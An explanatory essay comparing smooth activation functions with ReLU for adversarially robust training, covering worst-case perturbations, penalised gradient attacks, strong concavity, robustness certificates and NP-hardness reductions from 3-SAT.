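# Smooth activation functions versus ReLU for robust learning

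## What is a worst-case input, and what is a smooth activation?

A neural network alternates weighted sums with a nonlinear function, called the activation function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, has long been the standard. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its graph has a corner at zero. Smooth activations have much the same shape, but with the corner rounded off. The difference matters for robustness, which is how well a network performs when someone makes the most damaging small change available to its input or data.

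### Inputs chosen to do damage

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. Its output depends on its weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) scores that output against the correct label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to y. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training lowers the average loss over many labelled examples by moving θ in small steps against the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight.

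The gradient of the loss can also be taken with respect to the input x, with the weights held fixed. It then gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that increases the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied this to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and a photograph that it labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They moved every pixel value up or down by .007, according to the sign of the gradient. This is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The cross-entropy for "panda" rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96, because "panda" could have at most the remaining 0.7% of the probability. A small change to an input, chosen to raise the model's loss, is called an adversarial perturbation.

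Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to worst-case inputs because they are too linear. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, shifting each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 pixel values, weights of size 0.01 and ε of 0.007, the score rises by 10.5, though no single pixel changes visibly. Random shifts of the same size would typically change the score by only about 0.03, because they mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues listed ReLU among the components that engineers had designed to behave in very linear ways. Their criticism applies to ReLU's straight pieces, whereas the case for smooth activations is based on the corner between them.

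Experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, show the difference between random noise and a worst-case perturbation. With ε at 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled one type of network on 89.4% of perturbed digits. Adding random noise of the same size during training only lowered this error rate to 86.2%, while training on the perturbed digits lowered it to 17.9%.

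### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of such training as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation and S is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. S might contain every δ that changes no pixel by more than ε, or every δ whose Euclidean length is at most ε. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, with the weights held fixed. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights. In practice the search is approximate, because the loss of a deep network can have many separate peaks as δ varies. Adversarial training means training on the perturbed inputs that this approximate search finds.

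The fast gradient method searches for a worst-case perturbation δ in one step, using a single gradient computation. It replaces the loss with its tangent plane at x and maximises that exactly, which gives δ = ε·sign(∇ℓ) under a per-pixel limit and δ = ε·∇ℓ/‖∇ℓ‖ under a Euclidean one, where ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to the input. For logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, no allowed perturbation increases the loss more, but for a deep network the slope at x may poorly predict the loss at x + δ.

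Projected gradient ascent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step leaves S, the method moves the point back to the nearest point in S. The literature usually calls this "projected gradient descent", or PGD, because ascent on the loss is descent on its negative. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The local maxima it found were far apart, but their loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss could still exist.

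Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly classified more than 89% of MNIST digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 images, which are small colour photographs in ten classes. These figures are robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under a stated attack of a stated size. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### Six activations and their slopes

Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs f(z), where f is the activation. If f were linear, the network would be a linear function. In the table, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, φ is the standard normal bell curve, and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. Curvature means the size of the activation's second derivative.

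| Activation | f(z) | Slope f′(z) | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 for z < 0; 1 for z > 0 | no bound: the slope jumps at 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 0 < a < 1 | a·z for z < 0; z for z ≥ 0 | a for z < 0; 1 for z > 0 | no bound: the slope jumps at 0 |
| ELU, scale a > 0 | a(exp(z) − 1) for z < 0; z for z ≥ 0 | a·exp(z) for z < 0; 1 for z > 0 | 1 if a = 1; otherwise no bound |
| Softplus | ln(1 + exp(z)) | σ(z) | 0.25 |
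| SiLU | z·σ(z) | σ(z)(1 + z(1 − σ(z))) | 0.5 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | Φ(z) + z·φ(z) | about 0.80 |

*Fast and Accurate Deep Network Learning by Exponential Linear Units (ELUs)* (Clevert, Unterthiner and Hochreiter, 2015) introduced the exponential linear unit (ELU) to speed up learning, not to improve robustness to attack. Its negative outputs were meant to bring a layer's average output closer to zero. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU). ReLU multiplies z by either 0 or 1 according to its sign, while GELU multiplies it by Φ(z), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The sigmoid linear unit (SiLU) multiplies z by σ(z) instead. Both GELU and SiLU dip slightly below zero for negative z, then return toward zero as z becomes more negative.

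ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. Between z = −0.001 and z = 0.001, it changes by 1 over a distance of 0.002, a rate of 500 per unit. If the two points are ten times closer together, the rate is 5,000 per unit, and it grows without bound as they approach 0 from either side.

### What "smooth" can mean

People use "smooth" for several different properties. A function is continuous if its graph has no breaks, and all six activations are continuous. It is continuously differentiable if its slope exists everywhere and is continuous, which rules out ReLU and leaky ReLU because they have no slope at zero. It has a Lipschitz gradient if the slopes at any two points differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the points. This last property is stricter than continuous differentiability, because |z|^1.5 is continuously differentiable but does not have a Lipschitz gradient. For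 positive z, its slope is 1.5·√z, which falls continuously to 0, but between 0 and z the slope changes at an average rate of 1.5/√z, which grows without bound as z approaches zero.

A function can be Lipschitz without having a Lipschitz gradient. ReLU is Lipschitz with constant 1, since its output never changes by more than its input does. But its gradient is not Lipschitz, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when the input crosses zero.

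A Lipschitz gradient does not require a continuous second derivative, and ELU with scale 1 is the standard example. Its slope is exp(z) for negative z, which rises to 1 at zero, and 1 for positive z, so the slope is continuous. Its second derivative rises to 1 as z approaches zero from the left, then drops to 0. The gradient is still Lipschitz because the slope never changes faster than 1 per unit of z. With any other scale a, the slope jumps from a to 1 at zero. *Continuously Differentiable Exponential Linear Units* (Barron, 2017) fixes this with CELU, which uses a(exp(z/a) − 1) for negative z and has a continuous slope at zero for every positive a.

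ReLU's second derivative is 0 everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. A program that samples the second derivative at a few points will almost surely miss the corner and wrongly report that the function has no curvature.

An activation can be arbitrarily close to ReLU and still be smooth, but the bound on its curvature grows as it gets closer. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) counts an activation as smooth if it is continuously differentiable. One activation it uses is a sharpened softplus, ln(1 + exp(αz))/α, with α set to 10 to keep it close to ReLU. Its maximum curvature is α/4, or 2.5, which is ten times that of plain softplus. CELU's maximum curvature is 1/a, so as a shrinks towards zero, the function approaches ReLU and the bound goes to infinity.

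The case for smooth activations in robust training depends on how much the slope changes from one side of zero to the other, which is the same whatever slope is assigned at zero itself. Lederer (2021), in *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, doubted that differentiability at zero matters in practice, because software assigns ReLU a slope of 0 there and training seems to work. That is a fair argument about ordinary training, but it doesn't apply to the case for smooth activations in robust training.

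### The constant L and strong concavity

For a whole network the quantity of interest is the loss as a function of the input, with the weights fixed. Its smoothness constant L is the smallest number for which

‖∇ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

In one variable, cos z has L = 1 because its slope, −sin z, never changes faster than 1 per unit. The cross-entropy of a classifier with a single weight w is ln(1 + exp(−wz)), which has L = w²/4, so doubling the weight quadruples L. Applying a ReLU to z first, with w = 1, gives ln(1 + exp(−max(0, z))). The ReLU's corner at zero makes the slope of this loss jump from 0 to −1/2, so no finite L exists.

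Strong concavity is about having a single, well-defined peak. A function f is strongly concave at rate m > 0 if, for all z and z′,

f(z′) ≤ f(z) + f′(z)(z′ − z) − (m/2)(z′ − z)².

In words, the graph falls away from each of its tangent lines at least as fast as a fixed parabola. The function −z² qualifies with m = 2. The function −z⁴ also has only one peak, but it is too flat there to qualify for any positive m, and gradient ascent is slower as a result. After 100 steps from z = 0.1, each 0.1 times the slope, the distance to the peak is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on −z² and about 0.07 on −z⁴.

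Without concavity, gradient ascent can stop at a peak even when higher ones exist. The function cos z + z/10 has L = 1 and a row of peaks, each higher than the one to its left, and gradient ascent with small steps climbs to a nearby peak and stays there. If a loss has a finite L, subtracting (γ/2)‖δ‖² with γ greater than L makes it a strongly concave function of δ.

### Finding an attack and proving that none exists

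A successful attack finds an input on which the network fails, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but a failed attack proves very little because a better one might succeed. Xie and colleagues tested the same adversarially trained network with projected gradient ascent of increasing length, and its robust accuracy was 48.7% after 5 steps, 43.7% after 10, 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200. Each figure is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against a perfect attacker. The levelling-off is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a better attack of another kind.

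Earlier defences show why a failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. Xie and colleagues recount that some defences put non-differentiable operations such as rounding into the network, which spoiled the gradients that attackers relied on. The attacks failed, but the harmful perturbations still existed, and attackers could find them again by replacing the operation with a differentiable approximation.

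A certificate is a proved bound on the worst-case loss, or a proved radius within which the prediction cannot change. For example, a linear classifier decides by the sign of w·x + b. A perturbation of Euclidean length ε changes this score by at most ε‖w‖, so no perturbation shorter than |w·x + b|/‖w‖ can change the decision. A perturbation just over that length, straight towards the boundary, does change it, so the best attack and the best certificate agree. For deep networks, the certified radius is usually smaller than the shortest successful perturbation that attacks find, and only the certificate gives a guarantee.

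In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) devised a training method that gives robustness certificates when the loss is smooth in the input. They also proved that finding the exact worst case for ReLU networks is NP-hard. In their experiments with small perturbations, ELU networks trained this way matched or outperformed ELU networks trained on gradient attacks. They concluded that "using smooth networks may be preferable if we wish to guarantee robustness".

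## Why does smoothness make the worst case easier to find?

A gradient describes the loss near one point, but the inner maximisation needs the highest point anywhere in the allowed region. Without some restriction on the shape of the loss, no method can guarantee finding that point with little computation. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, gives the standard result for functions on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, whose value changes by at most K times the largest change in any coordinate. To guarantee an answer within ε of the best, a deterministic procedure that evaluates the function point by point needs at least ⌊K/2ε⌋^d evaluations, where the brackets mean rounding down. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit and ε equal to K/4, that is 2^784 evaluations, or about 10^236. Similar bounds hold for procedures that also use gradients or random choices.

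A finite smoothness constant L limits how fast the loss can curve upward. The loss can still have many peaks, as cos z + z/10 does, but a penalty on distance can be made to curve downward faster than the loss can curve upward.

### The penalised attack

A hard limit on the length of δ leaves the loss inside the limit as it was, with all its peaks. The penalised attack removes the limit and charges for distance instead:

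maximise over δ: g(δ) = ℓ(x + δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖²

The weights and the label stay fixed, so the formula omits them. A larger γ penalizes distance more heavily, which makes the perturbations smaller. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) write the attack in this form in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*. In their experiments, Sinha and colleagues use the penalty γ‖δ‖², without the factor of one half, so their γ of 2 equals 4 on this scale.

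### Why only one peak survives

Take any two perturbations δ and δ′, and move in a straight line from one to the other. A fraction t of the way along, the gradient of the loss differs from its starting value by at most L·t·‖δ′ − δ‖. Adding up the slope along the whole line gives an upper bound on the loss at the far end:

ℓ(x + δ′) ≤ ℓ(x + δ) + ∇ℓ(x + δ)·(δ′ − δ) + (L/2)‖δ′ − δ‖²

The first two terms on the right are the tangent plane at δ. The third is the most that the loss can rise above that plane. The penalty is a quadratic, so its expansion around δ is exact:

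−(γ/2)‖δ′‖² = −(γ/2)‖δ‖² − γδ·(δ′ − δ) − (γ/2)‖δ′ − δ‖²

Adding the two lines gives

g(δ′) ≤ g(δ) + ∇g(δ)·(δ′ − δ) − ((γ − L)/2)‖δ′ − δ‖²

When γ exceeds L, this inequality is the definition of strong concavity at rate γ − L in many dimensions. The objective g falls at least quadratically far from the start, so it has a maximum at some δ*. The gradient of g is zero there, and the inequality becomes g(δ′) ≤ g(δ*) − ((γ − L)/2)‖δ′ − δ*‖². Every other perturbation therefore gives a strictly lower value, and g has no second peak where ascent could stop.

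When γ = L, g is still concave but can have more than one maximum point. For example, if the loss is (L/2)z² and the clean input is 0, the penalty cancels the loss and every point is a maximum.

The argument also depends on using Euclidean distance. Sinha and colleagues note that a penalty on the squared largest pixel change does not add downward curvature in every direction. For example, with two pixels and δ = (1, 0), the second pixel's change can vary between −1 and 1 without affecting the penalty, so any upward curvature of the loss in that direction remains.

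Real networks can meet the condition at useful settings. Sinha and colleagues trained an ELU network on MNIST with γ at about 0.74 on the scale used above, and found the objective strongly concave for 98% of the training images. They suggest checking this approximately by computing the second derivatives of the loss at each training point. This measures the curvature only at those points, but the theorem requires a bound everywhere the ascent might go.

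### How quickly gradient ascent gets there

The objective g curves downward at a rate between γ − L and γ + L. The ratio of these bounds, (γ + L)/(γ − L), is its condition number κ. If κ is near 1, the peak is almost equally steep on all sides, but if κ is large, the peak may be a long ridge, where a step short enough to avoid overshooting on the steep sides makes little progress along the top.

Chewi shows that the best fixed step size is 2 divided by the sum of the two curvature bounds, and that each step then multiplies the distance to the peak by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). For the penalised attack the step size comes to 1/γ and the factor to L/γ. A direct argument gives the same factor. The gradient of g at δ is ∇ℓ(x + δ) − γδ, so a step of size 1/γ from δ lands on

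δ_new = ∇ℓ(x + δ)/γ

The old perturbation cancels out, and the peak δ* satisfies the same equation with δ* on both sides. The new distance to the peak is therefore ‖∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x + δ*)‖/γ, which is at most L/γ times the old distance. This version of the argument doesn't use second derivatives, so it applies to ELU, whose second derivative jumps at zero.

Multiplying the error by a fixed factor below 1 at each step is called a linear rate. It is fast unless γ is close to L:

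| γ | Condition number | Distance left after each step, at most | Steps to cut the distance 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10L | 1.2 | 10% | 3 |
| 2L | 3 | 50% | 10 |
| 1.1L | 21 | 91% | 73 |
| 1.01L | 201 | 99% | 695 |

A smaller step size, 1/(γ + L), has a weaker guarantee. Each such step multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − 1/κ, according to a theorem in the *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023). At γ = 2L, guaranteeing the thousandfold reduction in distance takes 35 steps instead of 10. Sinha and colleagues used 15 steps, starting from the clean input. In a theorem about this attack, Farnia and colleagues assume that the factor L/γ is at most 1 − τ for some fixed τ between 0 and 1.

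### The same search with ReLU and with ELU

One variable is enough to show what goes wrong with ReLU. Let the activation f itself play the part of the loss, set γ = 2, and start from the clean input z₀ = −0.1. The attack then maximises

f(z) − (z + 0.1)²

With ReLU, f and its slope are both zero at the start. The penalty's slope is also zero there because the distance moved is zero, so gradient ascent stays at the start, where the objective is 0. For positive z, however, the objective is z − (z + 0.1)², which peaks at 0.15 when z = 0.4. A shallow valley separates the starting point from this peak, with its lowest value, −0.01, at z = 0.

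With ELU at scale 1, L is 1, so γ is twice L and the theorem applies. The slope at the start is exp(−0.1), or about 0.905. One step of size 1/γ moves z from −0.1 to 0.352. ELU's slope there is exactly 1, and a second step moves z to 0.4.

The ReLU failure does not depend on these particular numbers. For a general γ and a start z₀ just below zero, the peak on the right is at z₀ + 1/γ and has value z₀ + 1/(2γ). That value is positive whenever z₀ lies between −1/(2γ) and 0, but gradient ascent from any of these starts stays at a value of 0 and misses the peak. This range of starts is 0.25 wide at γ = 2, 0.025 at γ = 20 and 0.0025 at γ = 200. It never disappears, so the guarantee that holds for ELU when γ exceeds 1 does not hold for ReLU at any γ.

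A function can have a derivative everywhere and still have this problem. The sharpened softplus has derivatives of every order, but raising α from 10 to 100 raises its L to 25, far above a γ of 2. Its slope at −0.1 is about 0.00005, so at γ = 2 ascent stops roughly 0.00002 from where it began and fails as it does with ReLU.

### Only upward kinks do harm

Strong concavity needs a limit only on how fast the slope of the loss can rise. ReLU's corner is a convex kink, where the slope rises suddenly. The function −max(0, z) is concave because its slope drops from 0 to −1 at the kink, so subtracting the penalty gives a strongly concave objective with a single peak for every positive γ.

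A downward kink does slow the search, because the maximum can be exactly at the kink. With −max(0, z), γ = 2 and a clean input of 0.1, the maximum is at z = 0, but gradient ascent with step size 1/γ alternates between 0.1 and −0.4 forever. Gradually shrinking the step size towards zero makes it converge, but no longer at a linear rate.

A network generally cannot avoid upward kinks, because its weights take both signs. A hidden unit that enters the next layer with weight a contributes a·max(0, w·x + b), which kinks upward if a is positive and downward if a is negative. The loss can reverse this direction. With two labels and cross-entropy, raising the network's score lowers the loss for one label and raises it for the other, so the same ReLU kinks the loss downward for inputs with one label and upward for inputs with the other. Choosing the signs of the weights to avoid upward kinks for one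 class would therefore produce them for the other.

Max pooling, a common operation that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, also kinks upward wherever two values tie for the largest, so replacing every ReLU with ELU does not make a network smooth if it still contains max pooling.

### The objection that kinks are rarely hit

The obvious reply is that a ReLU unit has a kink only where its input is exactly zero, and these points occupy no volume, so a search has essentially no chance of landing on one. Mądry and colleagues used this argument to justify their training method.

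The ReLU search above failed without landing on the kink, stopping a tenth of a unit away at −0.1. A maximum can never sit on an upward kink, because the slope rises there and would have to fall at a maximum. Kinks cause harm when they lie between the starting point and a higher peak, and perturbations often cross them. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, counted the crossings in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. A one-step attack that moved each pixel by up to 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units on or off and changed which value was largest in 20.60% of the max-pooling units. A gradient taken at the clean image doesn't include the effect of units that switch on along the way.

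Lee and Chandrakasan also measured how much this helps or hinders an attacker. They left the network unchanged but computed the attack's gradients as if each ReLU were a softplus, then retried the images on which the ordinary attack had failed. For most networks, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. The largest drop was for a 28-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers, whose accuracy under a one-step attack of size 4/255 fell from 49.74% to 39.69%. Part of that drop may come from attacking twice, because the ordinary one-step attack is deterministic and was run only once. Under projected gradient ascent, the same network's accuracy fell from 4.06% to 3.79%.

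So for networks like these, trained without any defence, kinks rarely stop a patient attacker from finding some damaging perturbation. This fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that the loss has many peaks of similar height. But it is harder to find the worst perturbation and know that it is the worst. Strong concavity guarantees that an attacker can do both, while a ReLU network offers no such guarantee.

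### What smoothness gives without a penalty

The bound behind the theorem is useful on its own. Applied in both directions from the clean input, it limits the error of the tangent plane:

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)·δ| ≤ (L/2)‖δ‖²

Suppose the attacker may use any perturbation δ of Euclidean length up to ε. The fast gradient step raises the loss by at least ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖ − (L/2)ε², and no allowed perturbation raises it by more than ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖ + (L/2)ε², so one step is within Lε² of the best attack. With a gradient of length 1, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the step raises the loss by at least 0.095, and the best attack raises it by at most 0.105. No such bound exists for ReLU. At z = −0.1 its tangent is flat and predicts no increase, but increasing z by 0.5 raises the output by 0.4.

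A loss that is easy for a defender to search is also easy for an attacker to search. Smoothness lets the defender find the worst case during training, but it does not make that case mild. Networks with random weights are a clear example.

### One step is enough on random networks

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with d inputs and k hidden units:

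F(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aᵢ f(wᵢ·x)

Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, each wᵢ is a random vector of length about 1, and the sign of F(x) is the predicted class. With high probability, one step along the gradient of F provably flips the sign, and the length of the step stays bounded as d grows. Since the input x has length √d, the step shrinks like 1/√d relative to the input. For d = 10,000, it is a constant times 1% of the input's length.

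The output F(x) and the length of its gradient are both of order 1, so a step of constant length along the gradient would flip the sign if F were linear. The proof then shows that the gradient barely changes during the step. For a smooth activation, each unit adds curvature of order 1/(d√k) in any fixed direction. The signs are random, so the k contributions mostly cancel and sum to about 1/d. Even in the worst direction, the curvature is only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Over a step of constant length, the gradient therefore changes by about 1/√d, which is negligible in high dimensions.

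ReLU has no second derivatives to add up, so Bubeck and colleagues count the units that switch. A given unit switches during a move of length R with probability at most R·√(2 ln d/d) + 1/d, which is 4.3% for R = 1 and d = 10,000. This bound applies to any single move, but the proof must cover every move in a ball at once. The usual method is to check a fine grid of points and show that the gradient changes little between neighbouring ones, which follows immediately if the gradient is Lipschitz. ReLU's gradient can jump over an arbitrarily small distance, so the proof must also show that at most 4d units can switch close to any grid point. Their combined effect on the gradient is about √(d/k), up to logarithmic factors, which is small only if the network has many more hidden units (k) than inputs (d).

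| | Smooth activation | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on f | Lipschitz, with a Lipschitz slope | none beyond being ReLU |
| Smallest width k | a constant | about d·(ln d)² |
| Largest width k | anything below exponential in d | about exp(d^0.24) |
| Bound on the gradient's change, for large k | shrinks like d^(−1/2) | shrinks like d^(−1/8) |

The last row leaves out constants and logarithms. At d = 10,000 the two powers are 0.01 and 0.32, so the ReLU guarantee takes effect only in far higher dimensions. These are limits of the proof. Bubeck and colleagues' experiments suggest that the attack itself works much more widely. They tried 10,000 combinations of random network and random input at each size. For networks with one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, a single step flipped the output every time. The same happened for networks with up to six hidden layers once they were large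 enough.

Later proofs removed most of the difference between the activations. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) drop the upper limit on width and cover ReLU and smooth activations together. They show near-linearity of F only along the gradient direction, instead of throughout a ball, and conclude that it does not simply follow from the activation's smoothness.

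*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to random ReLU networks of any fixed depth. It replaces the Lipschitz condition with a looser one that lets the gradient change by a small fixed amount plus an amount that grows with distance. The fixed amount allows for the kinks, and it shrinks as the layers get wider. Each unit in a wide random network contributes only a small share of the gradient, so the gradient barely changes when a few units switch on or off, unlike in the one-variable example, where a single kink changed the whole slope.

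Smoothness still makes such proofs easier. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove that one step of constant length succeeds on random convolutional networks with probability at least 0.95. Their proof requires a continuous second derivative, which excludes ReLU and, strictly, ELU, but they conjecture that the result also holds for ReLU.

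All of these theorems concern random weights, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity. Some kinds of training clearly do not preserve it. Networks trained on one-step attacks learn to resist them, but attacks that take more steps within the same distance still succeed. For a smooth network, the Lε² bound uses the gap between the two attacks to give a minimum value for L. If one step of length 0.5 raises the loss by 0.1 and a longer search within the same distance raises it by 2.1, then L must be at least 2/0.25, or 8. The guarantee of a single peak for the penalised attack on that network would then require a γ above 8.

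## Does smoothness remove the computational hardness?

When γ exceeds L, gradient ascent finds the worst case for a smooth network. Sinha and colleagues say the same search is NP-hard for ReLU networks, but their proof covers a different version of the attack, with limits on each input instead of a penalty on distance. When both activations are compared on the same version, the difficulty depends on how fast the loss can curve upward relative to γ, and a smooth activation can curve almost as sharply as ReLU.

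### From logic puzzles to ReLU networks

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody knows whether any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time method, which is the P versus NP question.

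3-SAT is an NP-complete problem. Its input is a formula with n true-or-false variables and m clauses, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed how to turn any such formula into a ReLU network. An input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and 1 − x gives the negation of x. A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

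1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This equals 0 if all three entries are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The ReLU keeps the value at 1 when two or three entries are 1. The network adds up the clause values, so its output is m exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

But the inputs are real numbers, and setting all of them to 1/2 makes every clause value 1, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues therefore tried to force each input x to within ε of 0 or 1, by adding units that compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that this requirement also allows other values of x. At x = 2ε, for example, both terms are zero.

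Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½). This is |x − ½|, which on the interval from 0 to 1 reaches ½ only at the two ends. Their simplest network has one hidden layer of 2n + m ReLU units and a single output:

F(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sum of the entries in clause j)

When every input is between 0 and 1, F cannot exceed n/2. It reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A fast method for finding the highest output of such networks would therefore solve 3-SAT.

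The difficulty comes entirely from the upward kinks in the |xᵢ − ½| terms. Without those terms, F would be concave and easy to maximise, because the clause terms kink downward. The kink at xᵢ = ½ forces a choice between 0 and 1 for each of the n variables, which gives 2ⁿ combinations.

### The box and the penalty

Sinha and colleagues' Lemma 2 states that, for some ReLU networks, maximising the loss over a box is NP-hard. A box is a region in which each input coordinate has its own lower and upper limit. They base the lemma on Katz and colleagues' reduction, but that reduction puts conditions on several outputs at once, whereas a loss is a single number, so Sälzer and Lange's network fits the lemma better. If F is the score for the wrong one of two labels, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + exp(F)), so the same input maximises F and the cross-entropy.

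Sinha and colleagues also cite the lemma for the penalised attack, which has no box. The lemma does not prove that case, but a small change to the network does. Start from a clean input with every coordinate at ½, multiply the |xᵢ − ½| terms by γ/2 and multiply the clause terms by γ. Writing t for xᵢ − ½, each coordinate then contributes

(γ/2)|t| − (γ/2)t² = γ/8 − (γ/2)(|t| − ½)²

This is largest at t = ½ and t = −½, where the input is 1 or 0. The penalised attack therefore reaches nγ/8 if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula. So for every positive γ, the penalised attack is NP-hard on some ReLU networks.

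The gap between the two answers is also wide. Suppose each clause has three different variables and no assignment satisfies the formula. Hiding a false clause lowers the attack's value least when each of its variables moves a third of the way towards the opposite value. The reduction is (γ/2)(1/3)² for each variable, so the attack reaches at most nγ/8 − γ/6.

The remaining case, maximizing a smooth function over a box, is also hard. The maximum-cut problem is to divide a set of linked points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. It is NP-hard even when no point has more than three links. If each point i is assigned a number xᵢ between 0 and 1, the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all the links is convex, so it has a maximum at a corner of the box, where every number is 0 or 1 and the sum counts the links between the groups.

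This function has derivatives of every order, and its L is at most 12. With a distance penalty and γ above 12, the penalized function has a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly. Without the penalty, maximizing the function over the box is NP-hard.

| | Distance penalty | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss | easy if γ exceeds L | NP-hard in general |
| ReLU network | NP-hard in general, for every γ | NP-hard in general |

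### A smooth activation can be nearly a corner

The upper left entry of the table depends on L, which can be very large even for a smooth network. The sharpened softplus ln(1 + exp(αz))/α has curvature up to α/4 and exceeds ReLU by at most (ln 2)/α. As α grows, the function approaches ReLU, and for large enough α the 3-SAT argument also applies to it.

If no assignment satisfies the formula, the ReLU network's output over the box is at most n/2 − 1, because removing the penalty for a false clause requires moving its variables a total distance of 1 from their corners. With the sharpened softplus in place of every ReLU, the maximum is at least n/2 − m(ln 2)/α for a satisfiable formula and at most n/2 − 1 + 2n(ln 2)/α for an unsatisfiable one. These ranges do not overlap if α is greater than (2n + m)·ln 2, so the maximum still determines whether the formula is satisfiable. For 100 variables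 and 430 clauses, an α of 437 is enough.

For the penalised attack, the replacement changes the objective by at most γ(n + m)(ln 2)/α. This change is smaller than the gap of γ/6 if α exceeds 6(n + m)·ln 2, which is about 2,204 for the same formula. The network's upward curvature is then about 550 times γ, so the guarantee of a single peak does not apply.

At the other extreme, if α is below 4, the upward curvature stays below γ. The clause terms only curve downward, so the objective has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it for every formula. But we can no longer tell from the maximum whether the formula is satisfiable, because the activation is too rounded to push the variables to 0 or 1. This argument doesn't establish how hard the problem is for values of α in between.

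Choosing plain softplus or ELU does not rule out the hard cases. A network can reproduce the sharpened softplus exactly by multiplying z by α before a plain softplus and dividing the result by α. The same scaling brings ELU to within 1/α of ReLU. So the activation alone does not bound L, which depends just as much on the weights.

In Sinha and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the guarantee weakened as γ fell. When they halved γ from about 0.74 to allow larger perturbations, the objective was not strongly concave on over 10% of the data, up from 2%. They acknowledge that their method then becomes a heuristic like the other methods.

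### What NP-hardness leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all networks. The networks in these proofs encode logic puzzles, and the proofs don't show that training produces such networks. They also don't show how long the search must take, because if P equals NP, a polynomial-time method exists for all of these problems.

Until October 2026, a stronger claim could be based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time in the number of variables. Combined with Sälzer and Lange's network, the hypothesis implied that any exact search over the box needs time exponential in the number of inputs. On October 26, OpenAI published a refutation found by its AI. According to *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a Czech news report from Root.cz, the proof checker Lean verified a version strong enough to refute the hypothesis.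 The new algorithm's running time is between polynomial and exponential, so P versus NP remains open.

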